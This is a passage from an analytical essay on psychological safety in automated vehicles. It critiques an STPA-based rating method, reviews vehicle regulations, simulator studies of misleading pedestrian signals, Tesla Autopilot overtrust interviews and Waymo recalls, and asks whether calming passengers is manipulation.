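3. Find the unsafe control actions. A command can cause a hazard if the controller omits it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.
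4. Work out what could cause each unsafe control action.

In this model, a loss is anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death or a ruined reputation. Sirgabsou and colleagues argue that a passenger's loss of trust also counts.

### The pedestrian and the dog

In their example, an automated vehicle makes a tight turn into a wet city street at dawn, where plants and parked cars block much of the view. The passenger notices something moving behind a parked car. A pedestrian, pulled by a dog, then comes out between the cars, sees the vehicle and stops partway into the street. The vehicle could have slowed down and steered round them, but it makes an emergency stop instead. This startles both the passenger and the pedestrian, and the passenger worries that someone will run into the back of the car.

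In the first step, Sirgabsou and colleagues list 13 psychological losses, such as apprehension, shock and loss of trust, and give each a severity class. They then identify eight hazards, including "unexpected driving behaviour", a lack of explanation and a system that ignores the person's requests. Their goals include making sure the person understands what the vehicle can do and having the vehicle explain unexpected behaviour during and after the event.

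The control structure in the second step has a person who makes decisions, a driving system that commands the vehicle, and sensors and messages that carry information back. Sirgabsou and colleagues add the person's psychological state to the diagram, which is unusual in STPA. They then turn each goal into duties for particular parts of the structure. For example, the driving system must report the events it detects, and the person must take part in an awareness campaign and be in a fit state to receive messages. The person's duties may be reasonable for someone who owns the car, but a sleeping robotaxi passenger would fail to meet a safety requirement.

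The third step is to check how each command can go wrong. Braking can be too abrupt, too late or missing. A message can be missing or late, or contain too much information. In the fourth step, Sirgabsou and colleagues look for causes and give the result a Psychological Safety Integrity Level, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The table follows the two most important problems in this case.

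| | Abrupt braking | Missing explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main hazard | Unexpected driving behaviour | No explanation from the driving system |
| Losses linked to it | Trust, perceived safety, perceived control | Perceived safety, perceived control, perceived support |
| Unsafe control action | The system brakes abruptly during an emergency stop | The system gives no explanation while it makes an emergency stop |
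| Possible causes | It misreads the pedestrian and dog, or a component such as the anti-lock brakes fails | A software bug blocks the message, or the system can't interpret the scene |
| Integrity level | C | B |

Two further problems concern control. A person asking to take over too late is rated C, and a system not responding to the request is rated B.

### Where the levels come from

The levels copy those of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. An analyst rates severity (S1 to S3), exposure, meaning how often the situation arises (E1 to E4), and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). A table then converts the three classes into a level, which is equivalent to adding their numbers: a total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Anything lower needs only normal quality management.

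In the 2024 paper, Sirgabsou and colleagues used the example of a car with a brake fault that swerved from side to side on a motorway and did not let its driver take over. They rated exposure as E4 because merging traffic is common, and the driver's stress as moderate (S2). They rated controllability as simple (C1) because the vehicle had several manoeuvres available. The ratings add up to 7, which gives level A.

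That controllability rating depends on what the vehicle can do, but in ISO 26262, controllability concerns whether the driver or other people involved can avoid the harm. A passenger whose request to take over has just failed can do very little, and a rating of C3 would bring the total to 9, or level C. The same fright could get the lowest level or the second highest, depending on whose control the analyst considers. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) also see controllability as a potential problem for driverless vehicles.

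For the dog case, Sirgabsou and colleagues publish the levels but not the exposure and controllability classes behind them, so readers cannot check the level C given to abrupt braking. Level C requires the severity, exposure and controllability classes to total 9. If the severity is S2, as on the motorway, the situation must be both very common and hard to control. If it is S3, the harm is in the most serious class, whose examples include depression and anxiety.

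The severity classes come from a scale that Taibi and colleagues developed for psychological hazards at work. It sorts harm by duration, from a raised heart rate (S1) through psychological strain (S2) to long-term illness (S3). This suits hazards that people face for months, such as constant overwork. A hard stop lasts a couple of seconds and is unlikely to give most people depression, a point made in the 2024 paper about the motorway scare. The scale might fit someone whom a vehicle frightens every day on the way to work, but the worked case is about a single event. The ratings are also inconsistent. Fear or anxiety is S3 when it comes from a loss of perceived safety but S2 when it comes from a loss of predictability, and that difference would change the integrity level by one step.

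The psychological levels help developers decide which problems to tackle first. However, Sirgabsou and colleagues don't specify what extra work a C requires over a B, whereas ISO 26262 does this for its own levels.

### Gaps in the tables

Tracing each loss to a hazard and each hazard to a goal makes omissions visible. Four of the eight hazards, including unexpected driving behaviour, have no goal listed against them. The closest goals require the vehicle to warn the person, keep them informed and explain itself afterwards. None requires it to drive more smoothly, although abrupt braking is rated C and the missing explanation only B. Information is a weak remedy for this hazard, because explanations have raised trust in experiments more reliably than they have reduced fear, and a message can't arrive before an emergency stop.

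The 2024 version handled this better. One of its goals was for the vehicle to manoeuvre in the way that causes the person least stress, and it gave the driving system a duty to avoid unexpected behaviour. The revised tables omit both. The revision lists surprise and shock under loss of predictability, but it also doesn't link unexpected driving to that loss.

The wording of the unsafe control action is also a problem. Abrupt braking "during an emergency stop" describes every emergency stop, including those that save a pedestrian's life. In the dog case, the vehicle's mistake was treating the situation as an emergency, but that mistake appears only later, among the possible causes.

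A goal about motion would be easy to write. It could require the vehicle to slow down before passing gaps that its sensors can't see into. Sirgabsou and colleagues give no speeds or distances, but suppose the vehicle enters the street at 20 km/h and has 3 m to stop when it reacts to the pedestrian. It needs a deceleration of 5.1 m/s². If it enters at 12 km/h, it needs only 1.9 m/s², and driving 10 m takes 1.2 seconds longer.

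That goal would also help pedestrians. The analysis by Sirgabsou and colleagues lists no losses for them because it counts the vehicle's occupants as part of the system and everyone else as part of its environment. The researchers wrote in 2024 that the method could be extended to other road users. The tables would then need goals for how the vehicle moves, since people in the street can't hear a message in the cabin.

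The dog case also probably doesn't need a new method. Another vehicle is following, the road is wet, and the car stops just after a turn with poor visibility, so the passenger reasonably worries about a rear-end crash. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but has limitations, already covers a car that brakes hard because it has misjudged a scene. A stop on an empty street would have been a better demonstration, because fright would be almost the only harm.

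### A trial with engineers

The revised paper lists work with developers as a future step. In a companion paper, *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026) began that work by giving the method to senior engineers on Route 25, a Portuguese automated driving project. The engineers had already done the project's physical safety analysis but had never assessed psychological safety or used STAMP.

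The engineers analysed a safety monitor, software that hands control back to a safety driver if the vehicle exceeds a limit, such as 40 km/h. The scenarios came from tests of a real vehicle in a restricted area, in daylight, with no traffic or pedestrians. Using a guide and templates, the engineers found nine hazards and 14 unsafe control actions, and wrote seven goals. One of the problems that would be easy to overlook in a crash analysis was a system that intervenes and then goes silent, which leaves the driver unsure whether the intervention is over. The engineers agreed strongly that the method was clear and usable, and gave it 5 out of 5 for compatibility with ISO 26262.

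The trial shows that engineers without special training can complete the analysis. Sirgabsou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any driver felt less afraid as a result. They also wrote the guide, met the engineers regularly and judged the results themselves. Because only one team took part, the trial can't resolve the main doubt about the ratings, which is whether two teams would give the same problem the same level. When the engineers considered emergency braking without a visible cause, their remedy was again to explain it.

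One goal was to inform the driver before the system disengages. At 40 km/h, a vehicle travels 11 m during each second of notice. If the system is disengaging because something is wrong, the vehicle covers that distance before the system disengages. The 2024 paper suggests a trade-off analysis for conflicts of this kind but does not carry one out.

### What standards and vehicle rules require

Koopman and Widen collected definitions from existing safety standards, which give fear little or no place. ISO 26262 defines harm as "physical injury or damage" to people, and ISO 21448 uses the same definitions of risk and safety. UL 4600, an American standard written for automated vehicles, defines loss more broadly, to include damage to property and the environment and injury to animals. Under UL 4600, hitting the dog would clearly be a loss, but it is unclear whether frightening its owner would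 be.

Koopman and Widen think these definitions are too narrow for vehicles without drivers. They give the example of robotaxis that stop to avoid a crash and then block fire engines. They propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, including limits that the people affected impose, and defining loss as any adverse outcome. They don't discuss fear, but their definitions could include a rule against needlessly startling people.

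Some vehicle rules restrict frightening behaviour without mentioning fear. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out what fully automated vehicles need for approval in the EU. As adopted in 2022 (the EU has since amended it), its performance requirements include:

- anticipating other road users, including pedestrians hidden from view, so that speed changes stay gentle
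- signalling planned manoeuvres, for example with indicators
- aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² when the vehicle stops because of a fault or because it has reached the limits of its operating conditions
- giving occupants a way to ask the vehicle to stop

The first of these is essentially the goal missing from Sirgabsou and colleagues' tables, and the last gives passengers some control. For vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers, such as shuttle buses, the regulation also limits horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s² and its rate of change to 5 m/s³, except in situations such as emergencies, probably to stop people falling over. These limits don't apply to a robotaxi whose passengers all wear seat belts.

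A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The UN received the draft regulation on 28 July and is allowing six months for objections (United Nations, 2026), so the regulation can't count as adopted before early 2027. Countries that use a different UN agreement, such as the United States, will consider a parallel text. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises a draft of that text under six headings. One is the safety of interactions between the user and the driving system, but none is comfort or distress. A country can decline to adopt that text if it explains why.

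These rules rely more on a company's own safety management and safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) than on pass/fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A company could therefore analyze psychological hazards in its safety case without waiting for a test of fear.

The UN draft's closest protection for other people against odd driving seems to be a paragraph on unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes proposed British guidance under which ordinary actions such as slowing for a traffic light don't count as disruption, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. The guidance concerns the flow of traffic and doesn't settle whether a needless emergency stop would count. Experts have also discussed whether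 the draft's definition of "other road user" should include animals. Some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to return to the question in July 2026.

### Should psychological safety be mandatory?

The case for a legal requirement is strongest for people outside the vehicle. A company that frightens its passengers loses customers and so has a reason to improve, but it loses nothing when it frightens a pedestrian, who never chose the service and can't switch to a rival. Commercial pressure doesn't fully protect passengers either. The 2024 paper cites research suggesting that people may use automated vehicles despite fearing them, because they need what the vehicles offer, so growing ridership doesn't prove that passengers feel safe.

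The main argument against such a requirement is that regulators would need a threshold, and nobody has a reliable one. Two analysts could give the same scare an A and a C. Sirgabsou and colleagues designed the ratings for people with an average psychological state and no previous trauma from automated vehicles, which excludes the people a hard stop might harm most. Fear also depends on things a carmaker doesn't control. After news of a serious crash, a vehicle might fail a test of passengers' fear that it had passed a month earlier, even though it drove the same way.

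A badly written requirement could also make vehicles more dangerous. If a comfort rule limited braking to 4 m/s² in every situation, a car stopping from 50 km/h would still be doing about 35 km/h at the point where a car braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped. The EU avoids this by allowing harder braking in emergencies. But a rule with that exception would not address the dog case, because the vehicle treated the situation as an emergency.

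Regulators could deal with that case by checking how often vehicles make emergency stops and how often the emergency was real. The EU regulation already requires automated vehicles to record when each emergency operation starts and ends, with the position and, where appropriate, the reason. A limit on unnecessary emergency stops per thousand kilometres would protect the passenger, the pedestrian and the driver behind, and regulators could enforce it without measuring fear. They would need a separate rule, such as a minimum time gap, for fear that arises without hard braking, for example when the vehicle follows another car too closely.

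## When felt danger is a correct warning

Limiting needless emergency stops would remove both a cause of fear and a physical danger. Other remedies calm people without changing how the vehicle drives. That does no harm if the fear is groundless, but sometimes the fear is justified.

Calibration is the match between how dangerous situations feel and how dangerous they are. The idea comes from research on trust in machines. As Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) recount in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, earlier researchers argued that people's trust in an automated system should match what the system can do. Trusting it more than that is overtrust, and trusting it less is distrust. Perceived risk can likewise be too low or too high.

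| | The person feels calm | The person feels alarmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The situation is safe** | Justified calm, as on a smooth ride with a wide gap ahead | False alarm, as when the car brakes gently for a cyclist the passenger can't see |
| **The situation is dangerous** | Missed danger, as when a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that wrongly signals that it will stop | Correct warning, as when the car drives past road-closure signs |

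A situation can be dangerous even if nobody gets hurt. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody was still in danger.

### A thousand manoeuvres

Calming people can differ from calibrating their sense of danger. Suppose a passenger experiences 1,000 manoeuvres, of which 10 are dangerous, and feels alarmed by 8 of the dangerous ones and 200 of the 990 safe ones.

Only 8 of the 208 alarms (3.8%) are correct, but danger is so rare here that even a good judge would have many false alarms. When the passenger feels calm, the chance of danger is 2 in 792, or 0.25%. Danger is therefore about 15 times as likely when the passenger feels alarmed as when the passenger feels calm.

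Suppose the company tries two messages. A soothing message tells the passenger that everything is fine and halves both false and correct alarms. An informative message gives the reason for each manoeuvre, which removes 100 of the false alarms without affecting the correct ones.

| | Alarms in the 10 dangerous manoeuvres | Alarms in the 990 safe ones | Chance of danger when alarmed | Chance of danger when calm |
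| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No message | 8 | 200 | 3.8% | 0.25% |
| Soothing message | 4 | 100 | 3.8% | 0.67% |
| Informative message | 8 | 100 | 7.4% | 0.22% |

The soothing message leaves the passenger's alarm as unreliable a sign of danger as before and makes calm a less reliable sign of safety. A company that counted only frightened moments would still slightly prefer it, because it leaves 104 alarms and the informative message leaves 108.

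The soothing message prevents 100 false alarms but also 4 correct warnings, so it does more harm than good if one missed warning matters more than 25 false alarms. How much a missed warning matters depends on what the person could have done about the danger. A robotaxi passenger can do little except ask the car to stop or complain afterwards. A pedestrian can stay on the kerb, and a driver supervising driver assistance can brake, so for them a missed warning can be fatal.

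### Pedestrians who believed a wrong signal

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people learn to rely on a light that later gives a false signal. Sixty people each stood in a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds and decided whether to walk across a virtual one-lane road. An automated car came round a corner at 48 km/h and either stopped or drove on. Most times it stopped, a white band of light pulsed on its body. For 36 trials, the light came on only when the car was yielding. In the 37th, it came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car kept its speed.

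About 35% of the participants walked onto the road, not counting seven who had often walked in front of cars that weren't yielding. At 48 km/h the car covers 38 m in 2.8 seconds, while a pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s needs 3.5 seconds to cross the lane. Anyone who set off as the light came on was still on the road when the car arrived. Some had gone more than a metre onto the road, and the simulated car hit them.

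Participants felt the danger in the trials with a false signal, but too late. On average, they rated the risk in those trials between 7.8 and 8.9 out of 10. In the earlier trials, the light had lowered perceived risk, raised trust and led people to cross sooner. Most researchers who study external signals would count those effects as a success, but they also put a third of the participants in front of a moving car.

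The participants then had 12 normal trials and a second false signal. For half of them, the light had always come on one second before the car braked, and none of them walked out at the second false signal. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that they had learned to wait and see whether the car slowed. For the other half, the light had come on one second after braking began, and some of them stepped out again, perhaps because the late light had given them little time to practise checking.

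Holländer and colleagues had found no such collisions a year earlier. Their 18 participants each met an automated car 12 times in virtual reality. A green figure on its front meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it wouldn't. For nine of the participants, the display was wrong the ninth time. All nine waited, whether the car showed the hand and stopped or showed the green figure and drove on.

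The people who saw the green figure must have given more weight to the car's motion, so the experiment found no dangerous overtrust at the moment of the fault. But only four or five people saw that version. If 35% of people would step out, there is still a 12% to 18% chance that none of four or five would, so the two experiments are compatible.

Ratings of trust and safety fell sharply on the ninth occasion. More worryingly, they recovered on the next, although a person who has seen one wrong signal in nine has good reason to expect more. Only two of the nine people who saw the fault later said that the car had not behaved as expected.

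A later experiment at Leeds, *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024), tested a problem that could arise without any malfunction. The approaching car always slowed down, but sometimes only to join a queue at a traffic light beyond the pedestrian. It either showed no signal, pulsed a cyan light band or flashed its headlights. Nobody told the participants what either signal meant. British road rules don't accept flashing headlights as a way to give way, but drivers commonly use them for that.

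In the trials where the car was slowing for the queue, it hit pedestrians 14 times, 11 of them while flashing its headlights. It hit someone in about 6% of these flashing-headlight trials, compared with less than 1% for the other two conditions combined. Five of the 29 people in the analysis accounted for all 14 collisions. The unfamiliar light band was no more dangerous than no signal, apparently because people had not learned to obey it. A wrong signal may therefore be more dangerous when everyone understands it than when it is unfamiliar.

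Participants could still partly tell from the car's motion whether it was yielding to them. When the car was 6 to 39 m away, they crossed more than twice as often if it was yielding as if it was slowing for the queue. They also learned quickly, since nine of the 11 collisions with the headlight signal came in a participant's first two queue trials with it, though a pedestrian on a real street may not get a second attempt.

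People can also trust external signals before they understand them. In the two-lane experiment by Ye and colleagues, 72% of participants trusted the signals to improve safety, but only 38% said they understood them or had come across them before.

Whether signals make streets more dangerous overall depends on how often they fail. Suppose that at one in 100,000 crossings, a car wrongly signals that it will yield, and 35% of people step out in response. In a city with a million crossings a day, three or four people a day would walk in front of a car that wasn't going to stop. Emergency braking would save some of them, and people on real streets may watch more carefully than people in a simulator. The signals would also save people time and worry at the other crossings.

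### Drivers who feel too safe

With driver assistance, a person has to notice the system's mistakes, and a driver who feels too safe may stop watching for them. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, interviewed 103 Tesla drivers in 2022. All of them used Autopilot, and most also used Full Self-Driving Beta, a newer system that Tesla was still testing with customers. Both systems needed constant supervision.

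None of the drivers said that they distrusted Autopilot, and 93% trusted it. Only 42% trusted Full Self-Driving Beta, and 36% did not. The drivers were also asked whether it was correct that Autopilot had no safety issues, and 75% agreed. This wording invited agreement, so the true share may be lower.

About 79% of these drivers knew that Autopilot did not make the car autonomous, and 90% knew that they had to keep their hands on the wheel. But Nordhoff and Hagenzieker conclude that understanding the system correctly did not guarantee using it properly. Trust was associated with distraction, driving while tired and a looser grip on the wheel. One driver held the wheel on the highway only "to appease the system".

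Long experience can mislead drivers about how safe a system is. One driver with about 30,000 miles on Autopilot felt very safe 99% of the time. Suppose a system would crash on average once every 100,000 miles without supervision, more than twice the rate of injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark. About 74% of drivers would still cover 30,000 miles without meeting such a failure ($e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$), and they would feel that the system had proved itself. A system that often makes small, visible mistakes may keep its drivers more alert, which would fit the lower trust in Full Self-Driving Beta.

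The interviews don't show that these drivers were in more danger than others, because the participants came from Tesla groups on social media, described their own behaviour, and supplied no crash data. Some may have judged correctly that the system made them safer. Drivers with poor eyesight or slower reflexes said they felt safer with it than when driving themselves, which is a reasonable comparison.

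For *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) re-examined 99 of the interviews for remarks about braking, accelerating, changing lanes and keeping in lane, and checked whether the car had done what the driver wanted. It had not in all 37 remarks about feeling unsafe, and in 13 of the 54 about feeling safe. In these interviews, then, feeling unsafe was a reliable sign that the car had gone against the driver's wishes, while feeling safe was a less reliable sign that it had followed them. Going against the driver's wishes isn't necessarily dangerous, though. One driver felt safe when the car chose a lane that looked slower but turned out to be faster.

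### Alarms in 2026

In May 2026 a couple took a Waymo along Highway 101 towards San Francisco. According to the passenger's account in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), the car tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones of a construction zone and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting at the Waymo to stop. The Waymo eventually left the zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood. The couple feared for their lives. The account mentions no collision.

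Waymo's recall document supports the passenger's judgement that this was dangerous. On 18 May alone, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into Bay Area freeway lanes under active construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six others had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The cars either did not recognise the zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo said that driving at speed in such a zone "increases the potential for collisions", and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles.

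The report gives no probability of a crash, and nobody can work one out from 13 entries without knowing how often the cars passed such zones. But speed matters there. A car doing 65 mph (105 km/h) that comes upon a parked truck 50 m ahead must brake at 8.4 m/s² to stop in time, which is about the limit of its brakes. At 25 mph it needs only 1.3 m/s². The fleet's low crash rate gave this couple no reason to dismiss their fear, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. They could also see evidence of the danger in the signs, lights and cones.

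After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could improve how its cars responded to closures. A month later, its cars entered closures in the Bay Area. Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had "identified an area of improvement" and had voluntarily restricted freeway driving again. The second fix made the cars better at recognising construction zones and had them slow down when they might be in one. Freeway service resumed on 25 June. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered another construction closure, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A passenger who stayed wary after the June fix would have been right.

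Close calls on city streets are harder to judge. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation based on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos. CNN found hundreds of incidents in which Waymo cars allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians, entered construction zones, got in the way of emergency crews or drove into flooded streets. In San Francisco, people reported close calls involving pedestrians, cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. One cyclist is suing over brain and spinal injuries she says she suffered when she collided with Waymo vehicles blocking a bike lane.

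Waymo answered that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, which can be true even if the complaints are justified. Complaints show that something happened but not how often, since many people never complain and a few may complain about harmless encounters. A car that stops a metre from a pedestrian may have planned to stop there or may have seen the person too late, and the two look much the same from the kerb. The vehicle's recordings could show which happened, but Arizona lawmakers failed to pass a bill that would have required companies to report near misses.

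Waymo's lower rate of crashes with pedestrians doesn't settle the question either. If a pedestrian avoids a crash by jumping back, the crash count stays the same. The good record may therefore be partly due to the caution of people outside the cars, much as Watts and Quimby thought that fear might prevent crashes at frightening spots on a British road. Calming those people without improving the cars could make the record worse. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

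In late 2025, Waymo's software could let its vehicles drive past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records Waymo's view that this may raise the risk of a collision compared with remaining stopped, though "no such collisions occurred". A parent at the bus stop would have had good reason to feel alarmed, even if a passenger reading in the back seat felt nothing.

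### When alarm adds to the danger

Frightened people can also make things worse, for example by climbing out of a car into traffic or by grabbing the wheel from a system that was handling a hazard well. Documented cases are scarce. In the one that Maxwell mentions, a passenger escaped through a window after a Waymo drove into floodwater. The alarm was probably justified because the water was a real hazard. The account doesn't give the water's depth, so leaving may have been safer or more dangerous than waiting for help. Waymo had already had a serious failure of this kind with an empty car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how the car met an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. Waymo later recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and restricted service in severe weather.

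One habit described in the interviews with drivers who use driver assistance shows how a driver could take over needlessly. A Tesla driver almost always kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override the car if it braked suddenly. This protects against unnecessary braking, which can lead to a rear-end crash. But if the car brakes for a child the driver hasn't seen, the same habit cancels the braking. The driver reported no such event.

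The most common harm may come from avoiding the vehicle. The passenger from Highway 101 took an Uber home that night and has used Waymo only once since. If Waymo's crash comparison holds for the streets he travels on, each five-mile ride he takes with an average human driver instead adds about 1 in 65,000 to his chance of being in an injury crash. That is a small risk for one person to take for peace of mind, but it adds up over many frightened people. He could avoid the added risk by refusing only freeway rides, if the service let him choose.

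### Is it manipulation to calm people?

Calming someone without making them safer looks like manipulation, particularly when the company doing it also sells the ride. The charge is fair when the message would calm them just as much in a dangerous vehicle. A voice that says "you are safe" during every manoeuvre gives no evidence that any of them is safe. The same objection applies to the scripted reassurance in the draft instructions for Waymo's voice assistant.

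The objection doesn't apply to every attempt to calm passengers. A nervous passenger who chooses soft lighting or a quiet cabin knows its effect and isn't deceived. Comforting someone after a harmless stop doesn't wrong them, provided that whoever offers the comfort has checked that the stop was harmless. The objection also applies to more than messages. A vehicle could accelerate and turn so smoothly that its passengers never noticed it running a red light, and they would notice less to complain about than passengers in a jerky car that obeyed every signal.

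Defenders of communication can reply that accurate information about intent reduces both needless alarm and misplaced confidence. "Yielding to a pedestrian" explains a stop that might otherwise worry a passenger. "Not stopping", shown clearly and early, should keep someone on the kerb who might otherwise have stepped out. People do treat messages as evidence, since wrong explanations lowered passengers' confidence even when the car drove well. A company that accepted this reply would also have to send unwelcome messages. For example, Waymo's June fix makes the car slow down when it may be in a construction zone, and the company would have to tell the passenger that, even if this might frighten them.

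The reply is weakest when the vehicle's model of its surroundings is wrong. A car that hasn't recognised a construction zone can't announce it, so its messages would describe its plan accurately but leave out the danger. In the invented example, the informative message kept all 8 correct alarms because I assumed that it would. If a confident "continuing on route" led a passenger to dismiss some of those alarms, it would work like the soothing message.

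Passengers can catch some of these errors if the car shows what it has detected as well as what it plans to do. If the cones outside the window are missing from the screen, the passenger can see that the system hasn't detected them. That only helps if the passenger can stop the car or quickly reach a person who can. Kaleefathullah and colleagues and Holländer and colleagues both recommend teaching people about the technology's limits. That would help too, though the Tesla interviews suggest that knowing the limits isn't enough to keep people alert.

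Companies could also use passengers' alarm to find dangerous manoeuvres. In the invented example, an engineer who reviewed recordings of all 208 manoeuvres that alarmed the passenger would find 8 of the 10 dangerous ones, compared with about 2 in a random sample of 208. After the soothing message, only 104 manoeuvres would alarm the passenger, and the engineer would miss 6 of the dangerous ones.
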